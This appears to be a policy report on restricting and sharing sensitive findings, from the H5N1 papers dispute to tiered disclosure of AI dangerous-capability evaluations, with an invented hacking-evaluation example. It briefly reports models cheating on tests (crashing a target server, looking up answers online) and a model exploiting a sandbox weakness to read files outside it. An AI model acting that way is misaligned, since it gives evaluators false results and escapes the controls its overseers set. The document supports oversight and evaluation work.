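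CISSM, Steinbruner's research centre, published a sketch of how such a system might work. Approved experts would read the papers only on a screen, and a database would record who had seen them and what they did with the information. The World Health Organization (WHO) or a similar body would set up a temporary committee to decide who got access. In the longer run, countries would have to give a committee binding authority over research on extremely dangerous agents. CISSM acknowledged that this would not completely prevent misuse. The system would also have taken control away from the originators, Fouchier and Kawaoka, because the committee would have chosen the readers.

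#### Why the government dropped it

WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened papers under tight security, then considered who would run a channel, who would qualify for access and whether the details would stay confidential. They concluded that nobody could set one up quickly enough, given the urgent public health need and the complexity of national and international law. Some participants also doubted that shortening the papers would achieve much, because the methods were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

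Restricting the results also posed a diplomatic problem. Under a WHO framework adopted in 2011, countries supply samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses and share in the benefits of the research. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a March 2013 Congressional Research Service report, explains that some countries might see restricted results as a breach of this bargain and send fewer samples. Limiting what is shared may keep a CIA informant helping, but it may lead a country with bird flu to stop.

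Export law can cover information as well as equipment, but it normally exempts basic research that scientists share openly. Both teams lost that exemption because they had reluctantly agreed to limit distribution, so export law also stopped them from freely discussing the details with colleagues abroad.

GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that when the advisory board met again in March, foreign experts could read the revised papers only under special licences from the American and Dutch governments. They received paper copies and had to return them. Controlled reading was therefore possible, but arranging it for one meeting required permission from two governments.

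#### The second vote

The board met on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers, new data and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that specialists who had the full text of Fouchier's paper disagreed about what it would enable a reader to do. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the details could help officials spot dangerous strains and choose vaccines, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority thought the altered virus appeared to be as dangerous as its parent, and that the paper would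 help someone misuse the research in the near term. They doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to make much use of the data.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, recalled that officials told members they could not set up a system for sharing with only some people. That left publishing everything or publishing nothing, which GBH describes as one big reason for the change in the board's vote. The board itself mainly cited the revised papers and the public health benefits. Both accounts may be right, since the board did not say how much weight it gave each factor.

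Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that officials had stacked the meeting in favour of full publication. He also called the security briefing incomplete and useless. Amy Patterson of NIH replied that the agenda favoured no outcome and that many members had found the briefing thorough. *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports the exchange, although it appeared in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the meeting was closed and the briefing was classified.

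#### What the journals published

The US government accepted the second recommendation in April, but Fouchier could not submit the revised paper to *Science* because the Dutch government required an export licence. Fouchier argued that the work was basic research and therefore exempt. The Dutch government granted the licence on 27 April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

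*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in the first week of May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both included the details the board had originally wanted to withhold.

The legal dispute continued after the H5N1 findings were published. In 2013 a Dutch court upheld the licence requirement, and its ruling would also have covered similar studies in future, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court annulled the ruling in July 2015, but on procedural grounds. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) raises the question of whether this put the debate back where it started.

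### Faulty rules and missing administrators

Some of these failures came directly from the rules. Thirteen agencies had five definitions of For Official Use Only among them, so better staff could not have made the label consistent across agencies. Export law also undermined the channel for sharing bird-flu research, because a promise to restrict a paper removed the exemption that let scientists send it abroad.

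The government also had no authority over the journals, so even a finished channel would have depended on editors agreeing to use it. *Nature*'s editors later said they would not in future consider cutting key details from a paper or limiting it to selected readers. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for readers with a need to know.

Other failures happened because nobody was responsible for doing the work. The Congressional Research Service listed what the government would have had to decide before restricting the flu papers: who would store the details, how to assess applicants, and what penalty would deter readers from passing the details on. A law could set the penalty, but someone would have to keep running the storage and checking applicants. The Service thought enough federal investment might overcome these difficulties. It noted that the government already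 vetted scientists who wanted physical access to certain dangerous pathogens, and could use that system as a model.

The attempt to fix the SBU labels had a similar gap. GAO reported that responsibility for common sharing rules passed from the White House and its budget office to Homeland Security, which drafted a proposal but never issued it. In 2005 the job went to a programme manager who planned for a staff of 25. By November he had 11 federal employees, six contractors and no separate budget line for the following year. He announced his resignation two months later.

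A few agencies restricted who could use their labels. At the Energy Department, only specially trained reviewers could apply or remove the marking for sensitive unclassified nuclear information. The Secret Service limited its labels to staff who could also classify documents. These restrictions may have made labelling more accurate, but GAO did not test whether they did.

A well-run office could have given the advisory board a third option in March 2012, though an expert could still have filled in the gaps in the flu papers. The CIA's experience with ORCON also suggests that administrators would not have solved every problem.

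The board's majority and the six members who opposed publishing Fouchier's work agreed that the government needed a secure way to share dangerous findings selectively in the future. Patterson wrote in late April that officials were still trying to develop one.

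## Deciding which parts of an evaluation report to restrict

In 2011 the US biosecurity board wanted journals to print the conclusions of the bird-flu papers without the methods. That division would work badly for an AI evaluation, because some of the methods are harmless and readers need them to interpret a score.

### Who can use each part, and who can misuse it

Suppose a developer finds that its model can do much of the work of breaking into a company's computers. The headline finding is useful to a hospital's security staff, who may install updates faster, and to legislators considering new rules. Criminals could also learn from it which model to try. This adds little risk if they already assume that every leading model is good at hacking, but more if the report singles out a model with weak safeguards.

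Scores help researchers compare models and could help a criminal choose one, but a score can mislead if the report doesn't explain how the test was run. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 had both scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in which they had to pick one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which designed the test, asked them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier format may have hidden o3's improvement over the older o1. Readers therefore need to know the answer format to interpret a score, and knowing it would not help anyone plan an attack.

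Other evaluators can reuse test questions, but a question about making a weapon is close to an instruction when its correct answer is attached. Questions that appear online may also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to keep a large proportion of their questions private. Releasing even some is risky because a developer can use them to generate similar questions for training.

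The threat model is the developer's account of who might cause harm, with what resources, and where AI would help them. Defenders can use it to decide which step of an attack to make harder, but an attacker could use a precise version as a plan. A rough version is safer and still informative. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample in which a small group with undergraduate science training and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen. A reader can see from this why the developer tested whether its model could troubleshoot laboratory work.

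Outsiders need the elicitation method because a low score may only mean that the testers did a poor job of bringing out the model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques, such as giving a model tools, raised its scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US and the European Union, gives guidance on recording the method in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It asks evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, but an attacker could follow the same record.

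Transcripts let a reader check how the model got its score. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe what the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found when it searched its old transcripts. On one internal hacking test, the model succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8 per cent of runs, for instance by crashing the target server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. On another test, models looked up the answers online. The scoring system had counted these runs as successes. But a transcript of a genuine success may also show an attacker what to do.

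Finally, the report may describe safeguard weaknesses, which are ways of getting the model to help with something it should refuse. The developer needs the exact steps to repair the weakness, but anyone else who has them can use them the same day. ISED warns that publishing such findings in full would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook".

The answer format, the scoring rules and the scores of human experts are easy to publish because they help a reader judge the result and give an attacker almost no help. Prompts and transcripts are much harder to publish because an auditor needs to check largely the same details that an attacker would copy.

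### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) offers a scheme for sorting these parts in biology evaluations. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create a hazard, including an "attention hazard", where a report draws people's attention to a way of misusing AI.

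The table lists all 18 items in the scheme. An asterisk means that the item's tier may depend on the result.

| Tier | Readers | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods of public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; analysis methodology\*; key high-level findings\*; results on public benchmarks; study limitations |
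| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and outside organisations that help run tests | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; high-level model enhancements\* |
| 3. Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

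A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. For a public benchmark, the Forum wants evaluators to publish the methods and results in full. For a private one, it wants them to publish the model's accuracy and one example question, with hazardous details such as a virus's name removed. Public reports should also give the overall level of risk, the human participants' expertise in biology, and any doubts about whether the results apply outside the test.

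Evaluators can later restrict the items marked with an asterisk. If an example task contains hazardous information, it moves to Tier 2 or 3. If the analysis points to an exploitable weakness, the evaluators should not publish it until the developer has fixed the problem. A footnote also lets evaluators withhold the branch of biology they tested, which has no asterisk, if the results make it sensitive.

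The Forum's advice on naming models is inconsistent. In one passage, it recommends naming any model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help reduce the danger. In another, it tells evaluators not to identify a model with an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk, and makes no exception for models that people already use. A developer whose publicly available model has such a vulnerability could follow either recommendation.

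Tier 2 contains most of what another specialist would need to repeat the work, but the Forum would still keep a full threat model mostly private if the potential harm were very large. It would also restrict the detailed methods of uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with existing tools such as a search engine.

The Forum's experts disagreed about elicitation, which the table lists as "model enhancements". Many wanted evaluators to publish the details, but there was not enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. Publication would help other researchers reproduce the results, but some worried that it would also help people misuse the model. The Forum suggests publishing a rough description, such as the hours spent or the fact that the model had tools. This is better than nothing, but a reader who sees only that evaluators spent 300 hours can't tell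 whether poor prompting made the score too low.

Under Tier 3, evaluators may share a vulnerability more widely after the developer fixes it or after a set period (the Forum's example is 12 months). They may also tell a trusted network that someone has found a way to exploit a model, but not which model or how. Tier 3 also covers the training data that made a model better at a biology test, which the Forum would keep private partly for commercial reasons.

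Developers could use that last reason as an excuse, because the Forum's scheme, unlike the rules for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), does not forbid restrictions that merely spare someone embarrassment. A developer that adopts the tiers should record whether it is withholding each portion because disclosure would be dangerous, to protect the test, or for commercial reasons. An auditor can then challenge the developer if it has labelled a commercial secret as a hazard.

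The scheme was still current in summer 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to 31 July 2026, includes no later version. It also includes no equivalent tiers for hacking evaluations, so a developer that tests for hacking has to adapt the biology tiers itself.

### What a reader needs in order to judge a result

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, starts from the reader's needs. Its 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, comparison with humans or another baseline, and interpretation. A report can fully meet, partly meet or fail each criterion. The grades cover only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it describes the test properly.

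STREAM and the Forum's tiers agree on much of what should be public, including a redacted example question. They conflict most over elicitation. For partial credit under STREAM, a developer must list the methods it used for each test, including how it prompted the model and whether it supplied tools. Full credit requires much more detail, such as the process for designing prompts, the data used for any extra training and the limits on computing time. The Forum would keep much of that within trusted networks.

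McCaslin and colleagues propose a way around the conflict. A developer may omit sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement about them for the report, which they call an attestation. The value of an attestation depends on what the independent party did. It is good evidence if the party ran the prompts itself and got a similar score, but it adds very little if the party only received them.

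Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to reports on three leading models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They accepted attestations in place of sensitive details, but none of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the study is a poor guide to reporting in late 2026. But it suggests that the danger of disclosure was not the only reason for the omissions, since stating which score would have changed a developer's conclusion would not usually help an attacker.

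McCaslin and colleagues planned to update STREAM, but the current standard is still version 1. Newer guidance covers more subjects in less detail. ISED, for example, divides readers into the public, trusted bodies and developers, much as the Forum does, but recommends "a default posture towards transparency". In doubtful cases, ISED therefore favours publishing, as the CUI rules do, while the Forum favours restriction.

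The Forum's caution makes more sense for transcripts and safeguard weaknesses, because nobody can reliably withdraw them after publication. ISED's default is better for scores and ordinary methods, because publishing them would probably do little harm and keeping them secret mainly hurts people who want to check the developer's claims.

### When withholding gives the result away

According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has the ability, researchers may keep most of the details private. Each policy is sensible on its own, but together they let readers guess from the missing details that a model has the ability.

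Suppose that 10 of 100 evaluation reports contain an alarming result. The developers withhold the detailed methods from all 10 and, for commercial reasons, from 18 of the other 90. A reader who knows these rates and sees a report without methods can work out that the chance of an alarming result is 10 in 28, or about 36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before opening the report. If the developers never withheld methods for commercial reasons, the reader could be certain that the result was alarming. Soviet scientists drew the same kind of inference from the missing fission papers.

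Omitting the methods does little extra harm if the developer has announced the alarming result anyway. Omitting a single score can do more. If a report gives the model's scores on seven kinds of cyberattack but leaves out the eighth, an attacker learns which kind to try. ISED advises evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from the information they are given, and this analysis should include what readers could infer from omissions.

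Fixing the disclosure rule before testing prevents withheld material from revealing the result only if the rule doesn't depend on that result. A rule such as "We publish transcripts unless the model scores above 60 per cent" makes the result easier to infer, because everyone then knows that missing transcripts mean a score above 60 per cent. Under the rule "We never publish transcripts", their absence reveals nothing about the score. Adopting the Forum's tiers in advance is therefore not enough, since the tier of 8 of the 18 items may depend on the result.

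A rule that ignores the result requires the developer to withhold transcripts even when the result is reassuring, which is when outsiders most want to check that the model really lacks the ability. Attestation reduces this problem if an independent body reads the transcripts every time. Calling in an outside reader only after an alarming result would reveal that the result was alarming.

Unexpected findings are harder to handle. Suppose a developer has promised to publish its scoring method in full, and its testers then discover that the method exposes a serious weakness in the model. If the developer keeps the promise, it reveals the weakness. If it breaks the promise, it alerts everyone that there is something to hide. It can avoid some of these cases by giving every report a private annex with the same title, even when the annex is empty, and moving unexpected hazards there. But people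 will still suspect a hacking risk if the developer delays the model's release by two months and adds new safeguards against hacking.

Outsiders also have to believe that the developer fixed its rule beforehand. STREAM already lets a developer register with a credible third party, before testing, which results would raise its assessment of the risk, and the developer could register its disclosure rule at the same time. STREAM also lets evaluators change their interpretation later if they acknowledge the change, but if a developer acknowledged changing its disclosure rule, readers would learn from that alone that something unusual had happened.

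A fixed rule therefore works well for the parts of a report that a developer can foresee, such as transcripts and prompts. It works even better if the developer always publishes the headline finding, because readers can then infer much less from what is withheld.

### A 40-page report on hacking

Suppose Larkfield, an invented AI company, tests its new model, Wren 4, on 40 hacking tasks in isolated practice networks. The model solves all 30 tasks that involve ordinary, poorly protected systems and one of the ten that involve well-defended networks, for a total of 31. Nadia, who runs the testing team, writes a 40-page report dated 1 March 2027.

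Before the tests, Larkfield registered a disclosure rule with a government institute. Nadia now marks each portion of the report separately.

| Pages | Contents | Readers | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Findings and risk conclusion | Public | None |
| 3–5 | Full threat model | Government testers, the auditor, named security staff at other developers | Larkfield decides at a review on 1 March 2028 |
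| 6–9 | Test design, scoring rules, human comparison | Public | None |
| 10 | Total score and scores by difficulty | Public | None |
| 11–12 | Result of each task | Government testers, the auditor | Larkfield announces that it has retired the unpublished tasks |
| 13–14 | The 24 tasks from public benchmarks | Public | None |
| 15–20 | The 16 unpublished tasks, with solutions | Government testers, the auditor | Larkfield announces that it has retired them and found no remaining hazard |
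| 21 | Summary of elicitation | Public | None |
| 22–25 | Prompts, tools and extra training | Government testers, the auditor | Larkfield decides at a review on 1 March 2028 |
| 26–34 | Extracts from transcripts | Government testers, the auditor | Larkfield decides at a review on 1 March 2028 |
| 35–38 | Two safeguard weaknesses | Larkfield's repair team, government testers | Larkfield announces that an outside tester has confirmed the repair |
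| 39–40 | Limitations and disagreements | Public | None |

The twelve public pages give the score for each level of difficulty. Nadia restricts the result of each task because an attacker could learn from the full list which steps Wren 4 can handle. The auditor checks the claims about the model's hacking ability, so she needs the prompts and transcripts but not the details of the two safeguard weaknesses. Security staff at other developers can use the threat model to plan their own tests without seeing Larkfield's prompts.

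The full transcripts are in separate files with the same marking as the extracts. Nadia gives the section on safeguard weaknesses the same title Larkfield uses in every report, and leaves page numbers out of the public version so nobody can tell how long that section is.

She then writes the public summary:

> Larkfield tested Wren 4, with its safeguards switched off, on 40 hacking tasks in isolated practice networks. The model solved 31 (95 per cent confidence interval 62 to 88 per cent), including all 30 tasks on poorly protected systems but only one of the ten hardest, which were on well-defended networks. Professional security testers, given a day per task, solved 34 on average, including seven of the ten hardest. Staff spent 300 hours improving the model's prompts and tools, and checked every transcript for cheating and found none. Larkfield concludes that Wren 4 could help a person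 with some training attack poorly protected systems, but the tests give no strong evidence that it can break into a well-defended network unaided. Larkfield would have raised its risk rating if the model had solved at least four of the ten hardest tasks. Whatever the result, Larkfield withholds its full threat model, task-by-task results, unpublished tasks, prompts, transcripts and any safeguard weaknesses from every report of this kind. An independent auditor has read the prompts, the unpublished tasks and all 40 transcripts, and agrees with the score and with the conclusion about well-defended networks.

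The confidence interval is the range in which Wren 4's success rate on similar tasks plausibly lies. It is wide because there were only 40 tasks. The human scores show that people can solve most of the hardest tasks, so Wren 4's failures on them are evidence of a limit in its ability. An attacker would learn from these results that the model is good at hacking poorly protected systems, but wouldn't learn a method for doing it.

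A 12-month limit on restricting the safeguard weaknesses would be unsafe if Larkfield had not repaired them by then, so Nadia makes the restriction end when Larkfield repairs them. Larkfield has to announce the repair publicly so that people with old copies hear of it. Even then, other companies' models may have the same weaknesses, and Larkfield should ask those companies before it publishes the details. No similar event would end the restrictions on the threat model, prompts and transcripts, so Nadia gives them a review date, on which Larkfield must either lift each restriction or state a reason for keeping it.

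#### When the auditor sees too little

Suppose Larkfield's lawyer worries about leaks and cuts the auditor's copy to the 12 public pages and the threat model. Ingrid, the auditor, must decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion about well-defended networks. Larkfield plans to rely on that conclusion when it offers Wren 4 to the public.

The conclusion depends on nine failures, and Ingrid cannot see why the model failed. It may have been unable to find a way in, or the practice network may have stopped it from installing ordinary software that it needed. The second possibility is a realistic worry because CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025, notes that when models used the internet in the centre's tests, they most often did so to install extra software. If a fault of this kind caused six of the nine failures, Wren 4 might be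 able to solve seven of the ten hardest tasks, as many as the professional testers and well above the four at which Larkfield said it would raise its risk rating.

Ingrid cannot check the 31 successes either. Larkfield's staff say they found no cheating, but she has only their word for it.

CAISI suggests that evaluators who cannot share all their transcripts should share a representative subset or, failing that, the test settings and their method of looking for cheating. From the settings, Ingrid could learn whether the practice network allowed software downloads, but not whether the downloads worked. She needs the transcripts of all nine failures and a sample of the successes. Larkfield can remove passwords and other details that do not affect her judgement. The failures are likely to be less useful to an attacker than the successes. The lawyer has therefore withheld some of the safer transcripts,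 even though the main claim depends on them.

Unless Larkfield provides them, Ingrid should refuse to sign the statement in the public summary. She can confirm that the report describes the scoring rules clearly and gives a score of one in ten for well-defended networks, but she should add that she could not check why the model failed the other nine tasks.

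## Who has the right to control an evaluation result

Nadia's table lists who may read each page of the report on Wren 4, and Larkfield could also print "originator controlled" on the cover. But neither the table nor the marking binds anyone outside the company, because Larkfield, unlike Ruth's department, has no federal regulation behind its markings.

### Why a company cannot use the government's markings

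Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, Larkfield's report is not Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), because the company tested Wren 4 for its own purposes and keeps the results in its own systems. Larkfield cannot choose to make the report CUI, because only an executive-branch agency can designate CUI or limit its circulation.

A government contract does not necessarily change this. Larkfield might already sell software to the Defense Department under a contract with a clause on protecting CUI. The Information Security Oversight Office explained in 2016 that such a clause does not cover information a company generates for itself. The answer would be different if the department had hired Larkfield to test Wren 4 on its behalf.

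Larkfield therefore has to rely on a contract, on trade-secret law, or on a statute that restricts the information directly. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue a person who discloses its trade secret despite a duty to keep it confidential. The secret must have economic value because others do not know it, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The words on the cover are evidence of those steps.

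Larkfield's elicitation methods would probably qualify, because a rival could save 300 hours of work by copying them. It is less clear whether the safeguard weaknesses qualify. Even if they do, the Act does not stop someone from independently finding the same weakness by experimenting with Wren 4 and then disclosing it publicly.

### When the developer tests its own model

A developer evaluating its own models is the simplest case, and at some companies the usual one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations itself.

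A developer that produces a result this way may restrict or share it without asking anyone, unless the developer used someone else's material. For example, if a university had licensed the 16 unpublished hacking tasks to Larkfield, the licence might forbid Larkfield from showing them to an auditor.

A recipient needs the developer's consent to share a result only if they have promised to ask for it or have some other legal duty to do so. If Nadia emails the report to a researcher who has promised nothing, Larkfield still has copyright in the text. But copyright doesn't protect facts, so the researcher could generally tell others what the report found.

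### When an outside evaluator tests it under contract

Suppose Larkfield hires Pell, an invented testing firm, to repeat the hacking tests. Pell's staff produce the result and write the report, which seems to make Pell the originator, but Larkfield's contract may have limited what Pell can do with the report before Pell wrote it.

If the contract doesn't settle who controls the result, Pell would normally own the copyright in its report and could protect its private test questions as trade secrets. Larkfield would keep its rights in any secrets it had shown Pell, such as how the safeguards work. If the report contains secrets from both companies, both must consent before it goes to anyone else. A good contract states this in advance, along with what Pell may publish.

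In practice, the developer often tells the public what the evaluator found. In its system card, Anthropic thanks outside testers for sharing their results with the company and describes their work. One tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but the low severity rating was its own judgement of another party's finding.

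### When a government tester runs its own tests

If a federal agency tests Wren 4 for itself, the result is government information even though Larkfield built the model. The agency may mark the result as CUI if a category covers it, or classify it if it meets the standard for classification. Larkfield is then a recipient and must follow any limits it has agreed to. The agency does not need Larkfield's consent to share its own findings, although it may have to protect any company secrets in them.

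In the best-known example, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, began testing in April 2024 whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet for nuclear purposes. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

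NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, so Anthropic's engineers could not read it. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA instead wrote a list of warning signs for dangerous nuclear conversations at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. In a preliminary test on invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear-weapons queries and raised no false alarms. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

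The list worked much like the part of an intelligence report below the tear line. Anthropic could act on the list without seeing the secrets behind it, but NNSA decided what went into it.

The government also decides whether the work continues. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump ordered agencies in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company.

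### When several parties combine their results

Suppose Larkfield, Pell, a university laboratory and Orrery (a second invented developer) pool their results on safeguards. They agree that nobody will share the pooled material, or anything derived from it, unless every contributor consents.

Larkfield contributes a style of prompt that switches off Wren 4's safeguards. Pell finds that it also works on Orrery's model and on models from two companies outside the group. Pell wants to warn the two outside companies, and Larkfield and the university agree. Orrery, which is about to sell shares to the public, refuses because the warning would make people ask whether its own model was affected.

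Pell cannot avoid this by leaving out Orrery's results. Pell learned from the pool which prompts to try, so its tests on the outside models are also derived material, and the two companies are told nothing.

A rule like this would delay warnings even if nobody had a motive to refuse. If each of the three other contributors had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing within a week, independently of the others, Pell would have a 73 per cent chance of sending its warning that week. With nine others, the chance would fall to 39 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and real refusals would not be independent. The contributor with the most embarrassing result has the most reason to refuse, and often has the result that others most need to know.

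Joint ownership does not itself require every owner to agree. Under US copyright law, one co-author of a joint work can usually let others use it without the other co-authors' consent, though the co-authors must share any profits. The veto in this example comes from the contract, so the parties could have agreed on better terms.

They could let each contributor control its own prompts and transcripts, but agree on a short warning that anyone may send without asking. The warning would describe the type of weakness and how serious it is, and give a contact for details. A contributor could object only that a particular detail was hazardous, and a referee chosen in advance would decide within 24 hours. Pell could then tell the two companies to test their safeguards against this style of prompt, without handing over the prompt or naming Orrery.

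### When a developer's report enters an agency's files

Once Larkfield sends its report to a federal agency, the agency's copy can become Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) if an approved category covers it. Larkfield's own copy stays outside the CUI system. If the agency designates its copy as CUI, it decides which other officials may read it. Larkfield can ask the agency to mark the copy DL ONLY, which limits it to a list of named readers, but cannot require this.

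If the agency returns the report with its own comments, those comments may be CUI even on Larkfield's computers, because they came from the government. Larkfield must protect them if its agreement with the agency says so.

The most likely category is General Proprietary Business Information. According to the National Archives, it covers material about a company's products and business, including trade secrets, product research and performance specifications. That would fit Larkfield's elicitation methods and unpublished scores. It fits a transcript less well if the transcript is dangerous to the public but useless to a competitor.

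Larkfield should also be careful with standard wording. The warning in the DoD CUI Program's *General Proprietary Business Information* permits use of the marked pages "only for evaluation purposes" or under a financial assistance or loan agreement. "Evaluation" there seems to mean assessing an application for money, not testing a model.

Information Systems Vulnerability Information looks better suited to the hacking results. Its National Archives entry describes it as information that could harm information systems if left unprotected. But both provisions the entry cites come from the law on federal agencies' own information security. An agency lawyer might accept that they cover a weakness in Wren 4 if agencies use the model, but hesitate if they don't. The entry also lists no penalties for misuse.

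A provisional category for Homeland Security is broader. According to the National Archives, it includes information on "developing or current technology" whose release could hinder the department's objectives. The category would be of little use to an agency outside the department.

Some categories that sound relevant do not apply. Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information, for example, concerns the weaknesses of high-risk chemical facilities, according to the DoD CUI Program's *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, so it would not cover a finding that a model can help someone make nerve gas. If no category fits, the agency cannot create one on its own, because the Oversight Office must approve every category.

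### When the finding is about nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 can restrict a company's own findings without any contract. It does this through a type of classified information called Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines this as all data on:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
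- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Because Restricted Data is classified, it cannot be CUI.

Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains the doctrine that nuclear weapons data is secret from the moment it is created, even if its creator used only public sources. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which drew on interviews and public information. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

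Zhang and Henderson argue that a model may well be communicating Restricted Data when it gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb. If they are right, a developer that emails a transcript of those instructions to its auditor may also be communicating Restricted Data.

The regulation makes it less clear when a company's transcript becomes classified. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. This suggests that the transcript is not classified until one of them decides. But the same regulation presumes that new information within the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the department's classification director has assessed it. A developer would be unwise to assume that its transcript is unclassified.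 It should stop copying the transcript and ask the department what to do before showing it to anyone else, including the government testers it normally works with.

Most results from evaluations of a model's nuclear knowledge should not be classified. The regulation presumes that basic science and the general effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data. A score on university physics questions is therefore almost certainly safe to share, but a transcript in which the model corrects a bomb design is not. A plan for a "dirty bomb" using radioactive cobalt from a hospital would probably fall outside the definition of Restricted Data, since cobalt is not special nuclear material. Officials may not classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and must leave new information unclassified if they have significant doubt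 about the need to classify it.

Secrecy rules can also make an evaluation hard to grade. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in open literature. If Wren 4 repeats a claim about weapon design from a public website, an expert with clearance may not be allowed to tell Nadia whether the answer is right.

Some sensitive nuclear information remains unclassified. The Department of Commerce's *Basic CUI User Awareness Training* (2026) lists several such CUI categories, including Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, whose own laws or policies set special handling rules. Agencies should avoid mixing CUI with Restricted Data in one document. Larkfield would be wise to put any nuclear findings in a separate report, so that a problem with them does not delay the hacking results.

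### Rebuilding originator control by contract

Clark Hill's *New ISOO Guidance Requires Clearer Contract Direction on CUI* (2026) advises main government contractors to pass the applicable CUI requirements down accurately to their subcontractors. Larkfield needs a similar chain of agreements, because a contract generally binds only the people who make it. If Ingrid's audit firm gives the report to a consultant who has signed nothing, Larkfield can sue the firm but probably has no contract claim against the consultant.

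An agreement with Ingrid's firm could include these terms:

> The Report includes every copy, extract, summary and paraphrase, but not facts that the Auditor already knew or learns independently. The Auditor will use the Report only to assess Larkfield's claims about Wren 4, and will show it only to the people named in Schedule A. Nobody else may receive the Report unless Larkfield consents in writing and the new reader signs these terms with Larkfield. Larkfield will answer a request within three days, or within 24 hours if it is urgent. It will give written reasons for any refusal, and will not refuse in order to avoid embarrassment. If Larkfield refuses or misses the deadline, the Referee named in Schedule B may give consent instead. These terms do not prevent any disclosure that the law requires or protects, or a warning to the authorities about an imminent danger to life. The Auditor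 will report any unauthorised disclosure to Larkfield within 24 hours of learning of it. Each restriction ends on the date or event stated in the Report.

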